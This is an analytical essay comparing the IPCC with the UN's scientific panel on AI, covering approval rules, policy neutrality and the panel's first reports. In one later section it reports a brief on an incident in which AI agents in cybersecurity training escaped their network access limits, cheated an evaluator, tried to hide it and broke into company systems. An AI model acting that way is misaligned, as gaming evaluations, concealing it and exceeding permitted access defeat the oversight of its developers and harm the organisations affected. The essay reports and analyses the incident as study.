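The IPCC is unusual in its last stage, when government delegates approve each report's short summary for policymakers line by line. A sentence normally passes only when no government still objects to it. The authors sit in the same room and can refuse wording that their chapters do not support. *Politics of Approval* reports that the final draft sometimes reaches delegates a day or even an hour before the session opens, so they may have little time to prepare. The IPCC (2024) explains in a fact sheet that governments "accept" the long chapters behind the summary as a balanced view of the subject, without discussing them line by line.

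This procedure tends to make the summary cautious, because Saudi Arabia and an island state threatened by rising seas must both accept every sentence. It also makes it awkward for a government to disown the summary later.

Under the IPCC's governing principles, its reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", though they may deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies (IPCC). A report can therefore estimate how a carbon tax would affect emissions but can't recommend one. The IPCC (2010) described its information as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The negotiators of Resolution 79/325 almost certainly borrowed this wording for the Panel.

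### The two bodies side by side

| Feature | IPCC | The Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 195 governments, with hundreds of volunteer authors | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| Choice of experts | Governments, observers and the Bureau nominate; the Bureau selects | The Secretary-General proposed a list; the General Assembly appointed it |
| Working rules | Governments agree them | The members largely settle their own |
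| Government approval of text | Line by line for the summary | None |
| Frequency | A full assessment every five to seven years | One report a year, plus short briefs |
| Money | A trust fund of voluntary contributions | Existing UN staff and voluntary donations |
| Talks it informs | The UN climate convention, whose members can agree binding treaties | The Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting with no power to make rules |

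The Panel's independence comes mostly from not needing government approval, and the IPCC's recent troubles show how much that matters. At six sessions in a row since January 2024, governments failed to agree when to publish the next three reports. Many rich countries, small island states and the poorest countries wanted all three by 2028, in time for the "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya resisted, arguing that haste would harm the science and overburden reviewers (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes the same concern as one about "politicising" climate science to suit the stocktake. The October session in Addis Ababa ended without a timetable or a budget, which the IPCC's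 chair, Jim Skea, called a "profound disappointment" (Carbon Brief, 2026, *Q&A*).

On 4 December 2026 governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, said the IPCC could carry on, but "under very difficult conditions". This kind of deadlock can't stop the Panel's annual report, because the resolution sets the deadline and governments don't have to agree on a date.

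The dispute is also good evidence of the IPCC's influence. Governments would be unlikely to spend almost three years arguing over whether a report should appear in 2028 or 2029 if they expected nobody to act on it.

Some governments opposed making the Panel independent of governments. Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc of developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance on administration and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. As a result, the complaint that the Panel answers to nobody has more force than the same complaint about the IPCC, whose member governments set its budget, outlines and rules. People who use the IPCC comparison to show that the Panel is accountable to governments are claiming too much.

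The same independence makes the Panel weaker in other ways. No government has approved the text of its reports, so any government can dismiss them without contradicting itself. The Panel's 40 members, who have a year to write a report, will also cover less ground than the hundreds of people who spend six years on a climate panel report, and they will have fewer reviewers to catch their mistakes. Oweke points out that the Panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

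Funding is a weakness for both bodies, and the Panel can't count on even as much as the IPCC receives. Carbon Brief calculates that the United States has given the IPCC about $67 million over its history, around 30% of all voluntary contributions. That implies a total of some $220 million, or roughly $6 million a year, not counting the authors' unpaid time. This is little for a body with 195 members, and for several years the IPCC has spent more from its trust fund than it has received in contributions.

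The last row of the table matters most for the control frame. IPCC findings have an established route to binding law, because the governments that read them also meet under a treaty and can add to it, as they did in Kyoto in 1997 and Paris in 2015. The Panel's findings go to a meeting that can discuss them, but governments would have to create a similar route before they could turn those findings into international law.

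### From a request to a law: the 1.5°C report

The best evidence for the claim that the IPCC directs policy is its 2018 special report, *Global Warming of 1.5°C*. Within a few years, several countries had written "net zero by 2050", previously a specialist phrase, into law. Net zero means that a country, or the world, removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits.

At the Paris conference in December 2015, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. In the same decision they invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and on how emissions would have to change to stay within it. The IPCC accepted the following April. Governments therefore chose the temperature goal almost three years before the report came out. They were under pressure from small island states, and earlier IPCC assessments had influenced what the negotiators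 believed about the dangers of warming, but only the governments had the power to adopt the goal.

The IPCC approved the report in October 2018. Its best-known finding was that in scenarios where warming stays at about 1.5°C, the world's carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. The finding is conditional. It describes what meeting the goal would require, but not whether the goal is worth pursuing. The American delegation let the report through but stated that accepting it did not mean endorsing its findings, and nobody could compel the delegation to endorse them.

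Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, most governments wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused. The final text welcomed only the report's timely completion. Four governments were enough to block even this courtesy at the talks the IPCC exists to inform.

In Britain, by contrast, ministers responded within a week of the report's release by asking the Committee on Climate Change, the country's statutory adviser, whether the national target should change. The committee relied heavily on the IPCC's findings and in May 2019 recommended net zero by 2050. In June Parliament raised the legal target from an 80% cut to 100%. The IPCC report clearly prompted the ministers' request and shaped much of the committee's advice. But the target binds British governments only because Parliament put it into law, and a later Parliament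 can repeal it. The European Union wrote a 2050 target into law in 2021 and cited the same report as a scientific basis.

Even the report's influence is easy to exaggerate. In 2017, before the report came out, Sweden passed a law committing it to net zero by 2045, and a British minister said in 2016 that Britain would need a net-zero law. The report probably sped up the British decision and helped to fix the date, but some of these laws would have passed without it.

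Other governments read the same findings and chose differently. China set a target of carbon neutrality by 2060, and India set one of net zero by 2070. The United States joined, left and rejoined the Paris Agreement, then began to leave again in January 2025. The IPCC has no power to penalize any of them. If it directed policy, these dates would match. Breitbart's verb is wrong, though a critic could make a good case that the IPCC has changed the climate policy of half the rich world.

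### Where advice shades into prescription

A careful critic of the Panel would ask whether an adviser with that much influence can really leave the choice to others. Scholars of the IPCC have asked this for years, and it is a much better reason to worry about the Panel than anything in Breitbart's article.

Scientific findings can lose their conditions when others repeat them. The IPCC's 2018 report gave a date for reaching net zero if the world wanted to stay near 1.5°C. Newspapers turned this into twelve years to save the planet, and campaigners and ministers repeated it as a deadline that science had set. The IPCC did not write the slogan, but it could have guessed that people would repeat a round number from a short summary without the condition attached to it.

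A deeper difficulty is choosing which futures to study. In *The politics of anticipation*, Silke Beck and Martin Mahony (2018) examined the IPCC's use of scenarios that rely on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, mainly by growing crops, burning them for energy and storing the carbon underground. Hardly anyone had done this at scale. They argued that by featuring such scenarios, the IPCC helped make an untried technology look like a normal part of climate policy. Governments could then promise to meet a strict goal with less painful cuts in the near term. The reports did not tell them to do this, but the modellers had made one option easy to see and others, such as much lower consumption in rich countries, harder to find.

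The IPCC's account of itself adds to the suspicion. *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* opens with a 2013 passage in which the IPCC wrote that governments, by endorsing its reports, "acknowledge the authority of their scientific content". The IPCC concluded that its work is "therefore" neutral towards policy. That doesn't follow, because governments can agree that a finding is sound even when the choice of what to look for was political. "Authority" there means credibility, though enough credibility can make refusal politically very damaging for a minister.

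In *Cartography of pathways*, Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch (2015) replied by comparing scientific advisers to mapmakers. No map is neutral in the sense of showing everything, but a good one shows several routes, including those the mapmaker would not take, and marks the hills and tolls on each. On this view, advisers stay within their role if they include policies that people with different values would favour and report the costs and side effects of all of them. This seems a better standard than "neutral", which suggests that the facts have no bearing on what anyone should do.

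A report leaves the choice open if a government with different priorities can use it to defend a different policy. The 1.5°C report meets this test, though not perfectly. A government that rejects the 1.5°C goal can accept every finding and pick a later date, and several have in effect done so. The report would be less helpful to a government that wanted a plan built around a warmer target, because governments had asked about 1.5°C.

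This problem is harder for the Panel than for the IPCC because governments agreed on a temperature goal before they asked what meeting it would take, and they have agreed on nothing comparable for AI. If the Panel reported what it would take to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted cyberattack below one in a hundred, its members would have chosen that threshold themselves. That choice would be political, however careful their calculations. They could avoid making it by reporting the measures needed for several levels of risk and the benefits that would be lost at each level. But they would need good estimates for every level, and nobody has those for most AI risks.

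Line-by-line approval also gives the IPCC a partial defence against slanted findings. An oil-exporting country has a strong reason to look for sentences that implicitly argue for cutting oil, and it can object to them before publication. Such objections can weaken true findings as well as slanted ones, but the Panel has no such check, so its readers depend on the members to notice their own assumptions.

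The critic is right that no panel can be entirely "non-prescriptive". An adviser who decides which options appear in a report has real power over the discussion. But none of this amounts to directing policy, because the people in the discussion can still add an option, commission another report or ignore the first one.

### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026, five weeks before the vote on the Panel, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC. The order is in a White House memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), which covers 66 bodies and lists the IPCC under "Non-United Nations Organizations", although two UN agencies founded it.

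The practical effect was small, because the government had mostly left already. It had missed the IPCC's two sessions in 2025, the first American absences since 1988, and had given the panel no money that year. NASA had also ended the contract for the staff who supported one of the working groups. Scientists called this a de facto withdrawal, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*.

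The IPCC replied that participation is "voluntary, free and open" to all UN members, "with or without a formal announcement" (IPCC), so a country can leave by not taking part. The UN climate convention, which the same memorandum covers, is a treaty, and a government that wants to withdraw has to give a year's written notice. The rules for leaving differ because the convention creates obligations, while the IPCC is an advisory body.

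By staying away, the United States does lose its say over the wording of the IPCC's summaries, but no government has that kind of say at the Panel.

The withdrawal changes how the comparison sounds in Washington. JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet as saying that many of the 66 bodies promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs" that conflict with American sovereignty. AFP's comparison in February would have made the Panel sound respectable to many readers, but to an official who had just helped carry out the January order, it described the Panel as a copy of something the United States had rejected for promoting global governance.

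Supporters who want to persuade American conservatives might do better to cite the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, which the UN's advisers also named as a precedent in 2024. The committee has assessed the effects of radiation since 1955, makes no rules, and is not among the 66 bodies in the memorandum. However, the IAEA uses the committee's findings to shape safety standards, so this is also a case of neutral science informing an agency with real powers.

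### What analysts make of the model

Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, compared the IPCC with several other UN science bodies and drew lessons for AI. They concluded that keeping assessment separate from regulation "consistently enhances credibility", and they approved of the decision to give AI an independent panel. They had more reservations about line-by-line approval, which wins governments' support but is slow, brings political bargaining into the summaries and may soften their conclusions. They thought AI needed faster reports, more knowledge from private companies, where most of the innovation happens, and better ways to handle the conflicts of interest that come with relying on those companies.

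Their praise for the Panel's design deserves somewhat less weight because Lucia Velasco heads AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the Panel's staff. The claim about credibility also rests on a handful of bodies that differ in many ways besides their powers. A body without powers can still fail to persuade, as one of their own examples shows. Between 2005 and 2008, more than 400 experts assessed the world's agricultural science and criticised industrial farming, but the United States, Canada and Australia rejected the result.

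The Center for Global Development's *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* is more favorable to the IPCC and calls it a role model for new scientific panels. It is about drug-resistant infections, where the evidence changes more slowly than in AI and companies control less of it.

Oweke is more doubtful that the Panel has found the right distance from governments. In Oweke's account, too much involvement damages scientists' credibility, and too little leads policymakers to ignore their findings. The IPCC handles this with layers of rules about who may do what. The governments that created the Panel could not agree on such rules, so they passed a vague resolution "out of political expediency" and did not even specify how the Panel should settle its procedures. Some of the Panel's freedom therefore results from a stalled negotiation. Governments left 40 scientists to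 decide how drafts would be checked and how disagreements would appear in print. The IPCC's members had set their rules on these matters in 1999 and amended them at seven later sessions, according to the IPCC (2013).

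## What the panel has done since it was appointed

The members began working out their own rules on 3 March 2026, at an online meeting that Guterres attended from New York. They elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs the same day, according to the United Nations.

In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told the members that their work was scientific, whereas the advisory body that had proposed the Panel did policy-oriented work. He called them independent of every government, company and institution, including the UN. He also said the Panel was "dedicated to helping shape the trajectory of artificial intelligence", and he hoped its work would help decision-makers build effective guardrails. He was hoping the Panel would have a great deal of influence, but his remarks gave its members no authority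 over anyone.

Guterres expected the Panel's members to set their working methods within a few months, and they have published some of these methods. They serve as UN "experts on mission", so each has promised not to take instructions from a government or anyone else, and UN regulations on conduct and accountability apply to them. Three staff from the United Nations University help with drafting and answer to the Panel on content. The members publish by "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

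The Panel's first report doesn't explain how the members settle disagreements, although the United Kingdom had asked them in February to make this public. It also doesn't describe any outside review. The members left wider consultation with external experts until after publication, whereas IPCC drafts go through three rounds of review before publication. Reviewers might have caught a few errors. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous", and the summary compares jobs in 2018 with jobs in 1945, while the main text gives the earlier year as 1940.

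### The preliminary report of 1 July

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The report has 58 pages and 386 references. It covers seven subjects: the science of AI, its uses in fields such as health and farming, the economy, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, culture and child safety, and governance.

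The main warning is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's means of measuring or controlling them. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, so most governments depend on systems they can't build or inspect.

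The members describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who can decide now with too little evidence or wait until it may be too late to intervene. This framing leans slightly towards acting early. The report gives much less attention to the dangers of acting early, such as passing a bad law that is hard to repeal.

Elsewhere the Panel acted as a scientific adviser should. On jobs, it cited both an American study, in which employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others, and Danish data showing almost no effect. It didn't choose between them, and suggested that different institutions may explain the difference. It also listed questions that science can't yet answer with confidence, including how well existing methods of governing AI work.

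An experiment in Türkiye shows how a finding can be useful to a government without prescribing anything. Among nearly a thousand secondary school students, an ordinary chatbot raised scores on mathematics practice by 48%, and a tutoring system that gave hints raised them by 127%. On a later test, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than expected from their practice, and the tutoring system reduced this harm. An education minister could respond by banning chatbots, buying the tutoring system or leaving the matter to schools.

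The report gives some support to Kratsios's complaint that international bodies dwell on risk. Only one of its eight cross-cutting findings is mainly about how to gain from AI, though others mention benefits and the chapter on science, health, education and farming is largely positive. The members defined balance as judging evidence "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism", which doesn't require equal space for benefits and risks. Still, a government would find the risks easier to look up than the opportunities.

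The Panel left military AI out of its report, citing the limit on its mandate in Resolution 79/325. It did so even though Guterres, who had nominated its members, had hoped in February that the report would clarify how people use AI as a weapon.

### Sentences that come close to prescription

The main text of the report uses the word "should" only eight times, and one of those is in a prediction about the Panel's own findings. About 35 sentences in the findings recommend something by calling an action, investment or standard needed, required or essential. Most of them are mild, such as the advice that health projects must suit local conditions. None names a country that must act or sets a deadline or penalty.

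The table gives the sentences nearest to prescription.

| Wording | Subject | What governments still decide |
|---|---|---|
| "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" | Chatbots that harm users | What the law would contain |
| "The most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture" | Manipulation online | Which designs to restrict, and how |
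| "Liability, oversight and incident-reporting frameworks need to account for attribution and operational control" | AI agents | Who pays for which harms |
| "Rapid and coordinated international action on shared standards could mitigate risks" | Competition between companies and between countries | Whether to act at all |
| "A United Nations-based platform is also one promising option" | Talks between developers, governments and scientists | Whether to choose that option |

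The first sentence prescribes policy. A government that thinks its consumer law already gives companies enough reason to be careful can't accept it, whatever its view of the evidence. The IPCC's rules would have required a conditional statement, such as that legal incentives reduce harmful answers by a certain amount where countries have tried them. The second sentence is also prescriptive, and the third begins with the word "Regulating". The Panel's description of itself as "not policy-prescriptive" is therefore accurate with a few exceptions.

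The last two rows are worded more softly but are more useful to supporters of the control frame. An expert group created by the UN proposed a larger role for the UN. The members also started from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks that cross borders on this scale. The American government disputes that premise, and no experiment can settle it. They also wrote that the window to "coordinate global oversight" was still open, which a reader who opposes global oversight would not consider neutral.

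A government that wants light rules could quote other passages in its defence. The members wrote that most of the instruments needed to govern AI already exist, which weakens the case for a new agency. They warned that keeping all minors away from generative AI would block good uses in education and health. They also called open-source AI a critical pillar of modern technology, though they noted that nobody can recall a model after its release.

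### The Global Dialogue and Guterres's calls for shared rules

At the launch on 1 July, Guterres told reporters that he would draw "a single lesson" from the report: unless countries agree on common rules, they and their citizens will lose influence over where AI leads. He told governments "Do not wait", according to the United Nations. He then handed over to Bengio and Ressa, saying he did so out of respect for the Panel's independence.

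Guterres drew that lesson himself from the panel's finding that countries relying on foreign AI may lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. A country could respond by building its own systems, buying from several suppliers or negotiating shared rules, but Guterres mentioned only the rules. The IPCC's finding about net zero lost its condition over months of retelling, whereas the head of the UN turned the panel's finding into an argument for international rules in a speech on the morning the UN published it.

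UN staff made the message even stronger. UN News' *AI explained* carried the subtitle "Why the world needs to act now" and said the report warned that the window for "effective global governance" might not stay open. The co-chairs themselves called the report a common baseline of evidence for governments everywhere, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded.

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the UN expected more than 30 of the Panel's 40 members to be there. In ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, Bengio complained that commercial and geopolitical interests were largely dictating the speed and direction of AI. "We need a coordinated international and democratic approach", he said. This is a political recommendation, stronger than most in the report he had just co-chaired. Members of a scientific panel are free to hold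 such views, but audiences won't always notice when a co-chair moves from summarising evidence to giving an opinion.

Under Resolution 79/325, the Dialogue's two co-chairs summarise the discussion, and no agreed text is planned before the 2027 session. The Geneva meeting could therefore produce a record of governments' views but no rules. But Guterres wanted it to start turning science into "shared action", and he told the delegates that it must give the world direction.

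In February, the Press Trust of India had reported him as saying that regulation was not the UN's role, and he had hoped only that the Dialogue might "eventually" reach "some possible consensus". By July he was urging governments to agree on shared rules without delay, and in November he called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight. The two positions are compatible if governments write the rules and the UN hosts the talks. But his emphasis changed greatly in five months, and anyone who took the February statement as a full account of his aims would have been misled.

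### The brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On 21 September the Panel published its first thematic brief, about an incident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got around the limits on their network access. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Panel's page introducing the brief.

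The members concluded that more capable systems with the wrong goals may get better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. OpenAI and Hugging Face had stopped this activity, but the Panel did not think this showed that people will keep control of more capable agents. The members did not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control might be. They also argued that no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern, which is a reason to share reports across borders.

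The brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options "rather than issuing recommendations". The statements around it were bolder:

- The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), announced that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". In it Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, said, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".
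- A UN News article, republished as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), reported that the whole Panel had "called" for safeguards to be adapted because "current firewalls" were unravelling.

The UN's own news service had presented one member's opinion as the Panel's demand, and a general model of safety as a set of firewalls. AFP had changed meanings in a similar way in its February reports.

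The press release also states that AI safety may be turning into "a matter of collective security", and not only something for companies to manage. This is the phrase most likely to worry a critic, because at the UN collective security usually means states acting together against threats to peace, which is the Security Council's responsibility. The members may have meant only that failures can spread from one country to another. They wrote "may", and nothing in the brief gives the Council a new power, but the phrase still associates AI safety with the part of the UN that has real authority.

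### Whether the brief counts as synthesising research

The Panel's mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research, but commenting on one company's accident two months after it ended looks more like accident investigation.

However, the members relied on the two companies' disclosures, an independent inquiry by METR (an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models), and earlier research into agents that pursue the wrong goals. They did not conduct their own investigation, and they had no power to demand OpenAI's records and sent nobody there. The brief is near the edge of the panel's mandate but within it, since Resolution 79/325 lets members write briefs on subjects of their choice. It would also be odd if a panel created because AI moves quickly had to wait years for a body of research to form.

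One case can support only limited conclusions. A synthesis is stronger when it draws on many studies whose errors differ, but two of the three main accounts here came from companies with an interest in how the story was told. The timing also served a political purpose. The Panel released an "advance unedited version" of the brief as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, which gave it a large audience before editing was finished. A photograph published with a critical article in Tech Policy Press shows Bengio at a Security Council meeting on AI two days later.

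*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects to the choice of case. It argues that the Panel assumed the failure was specific to AI agents, when it could have been an ordinary failure of secure design and supervision that happened to involve one. By choosing which incident to study first, the Panel helped decide which kind of danger governments would discuss. Scholars have noticed the same power in the IPCC's choice of scenarios.

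### Critics who want the panel to blame companies more

Tucker and colleagues' larger complaint was about responsibility. They argued that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, since the company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak. They objected to language that makes software sound like a culprit, such as a description of agents that "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all". The members had included a disclaimer that words like "cheat" and "try" do not imply a human mind, but Tucker and colleagues found the brief inconsistent with it.

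Tucker and colleagues wanted the Panel to rely on corporate liability, the rule that companies pay for the harm they cause. They thought the Panel had favored technical fixes over a tool that already works. The brief does discuss liability, along with the difficulty of proving what caused a loss and the possibility that a loss is too large for one company to cover.

The criticism is partly fair. The Panel's press release did call neglect of basic cybersecurity "the default interpretation and immediate lesson", so the members had not ignored the company's part. But they called the agents' behaviour the graver concern, and the title of the brief is about misalignment, meaning AI with the wrong goals. Both explanations can be true, because the company can be at fault for neglecting security while the agents' behaviour still needs explaining.

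The July report drew a similar objection. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to its definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", which doesn't mention the people who design or train them. Salvaggio compared it with earlier definitions from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the EU, and argued that people were gradually disappearing from the wording. The wording matters in practice because lawmakers often copy definitions from respected sources.

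The definition is weak, but the charge goes too far as a description of the whole report, because the Panel says plainly elsewhere who makes the choices. Salvaggio himself quotes its finding that "design and deployment decisions" are the main drivers of harm from online persuasion. The members also wrote that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and that private firms make the decisions about safeguards and release.

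A third complaint concerned concentrated power. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* agreed with the Panel that countries can gain access to AI while losing control over it, but rejected the remedy. A country that builds its own data centres may still fill them with NVIDIA's chips and run OpenAI's models on them through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. More money for such projects from Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI could therefore deepen the country's dependence on a few companies.

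The article called the fund the Panel's "proposed response", but the members wrote only that financing of this kind, including the fund, "may help". The misreading is understandable, because a panel that names only one proposal appears to endorse it. The members would have done better to describe several ways of reducing dependence and the drawbacks of each.

All three groups of critics wanted the Panel to be tougher on companies, and following their advice would have made it more prescriptive. They worried about which ideas its reports would spread, and none described it as a body that gives orders.

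### Donors, employers and conflicts of interest

The preliminary report lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors, and the staff wrote that the Panel could not have done its work without them. A week after publication, Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* pointed out that the report does not give the amounts donated, and argued that naming donors is not the same as managing their influence. The article also asked whether governments filter the text and who sets the Panel's agenda.

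The UN has answered the first of those questions, since neither governments nor UN officials approve the findings. The second is harder to answer because the members choose the subjects of their briefs but also wrote that the Panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". That readiness makes the Panel more responsive to governments and a little less independent of them.

The dispute sharpened on 25 September, when the British newspaper Byline Times published Ahmed's (2026) investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*. Ahmed reported that the supposedly independent Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies the Panel had assessed. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the newspaper exposed the ties.

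An acknowledged conflict of interest justifies closer scrutiny of the work, but it doesn't prove that anyone distorted a finding. It is only slightly reassuring that the brief published four days earlier was unflattering to OpenAI, because Tucker and colleagues argue that tales of uncontrollable agents hype the models, and a donor might also sincerely want the Panel to stress catastrophic risk. Members' disclosures are not public, so outsiders can't tell which interests the UN knew about when it appointed them.

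Some members' commercial interests were public when Guterres announced the nominees. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) reported that Joëlle Barral is a senior director at Google DeepMind and that Girmaw Abebe Tadesse is a principal research scientist at Microsoft. The July report's account of open-source AI mentions Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and GigaChat, from the Russian bank Sberbank, and all three companies employ members of the Panel. The Panel could have told readers about this connection, even though any survey of the subject would include Llama and the report includes a disclaimer that naming a product is not an endorsement.

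Bengio's position raises a question about ideas more than money. According to the United Nations, he is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. He is also the first author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Panel cites that report at least six times and took the evidence dilemma from it. Citing it is normal because it is a broad review of research, but treating the two reports as separate confirmations of the same warning would count some of the evidence twice.

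### Effects on laws and rules so far

Neither the Panel's supporters nor its critics have identified a national law, regulation or UN rule that cites its work. In July Salvaggio still wrote about policies the report would inform in future, and in October Tucker and colleagues worried about the precedent the brief set, not about any measure based on it. Five months is too short for most parliaments to pass a law, so this is only weak evidence that the Panel lacks influence. It is somewhat better evidence against the claim that the Panel directs policy, since an instruction would take less than five months to appear.

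The Panel's website lists two publications, the preliminary report and the September brief. The members plan further briefs on the environment, child safety and how well the tools for governing AI work, and perhaps on courts, financial markets and space. The governance brief will be the most revealing, because the members will have to compare the laws of countries that disagree about regulation, including the United States, China and EU members. Their next annual report is due before the second Global Dialogue, scheduled for May 2027 in New York, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. Governments will try to agree on common understandings about AI at that meeting, so it will be the first time the Panel's evidence reaches a negotiation.
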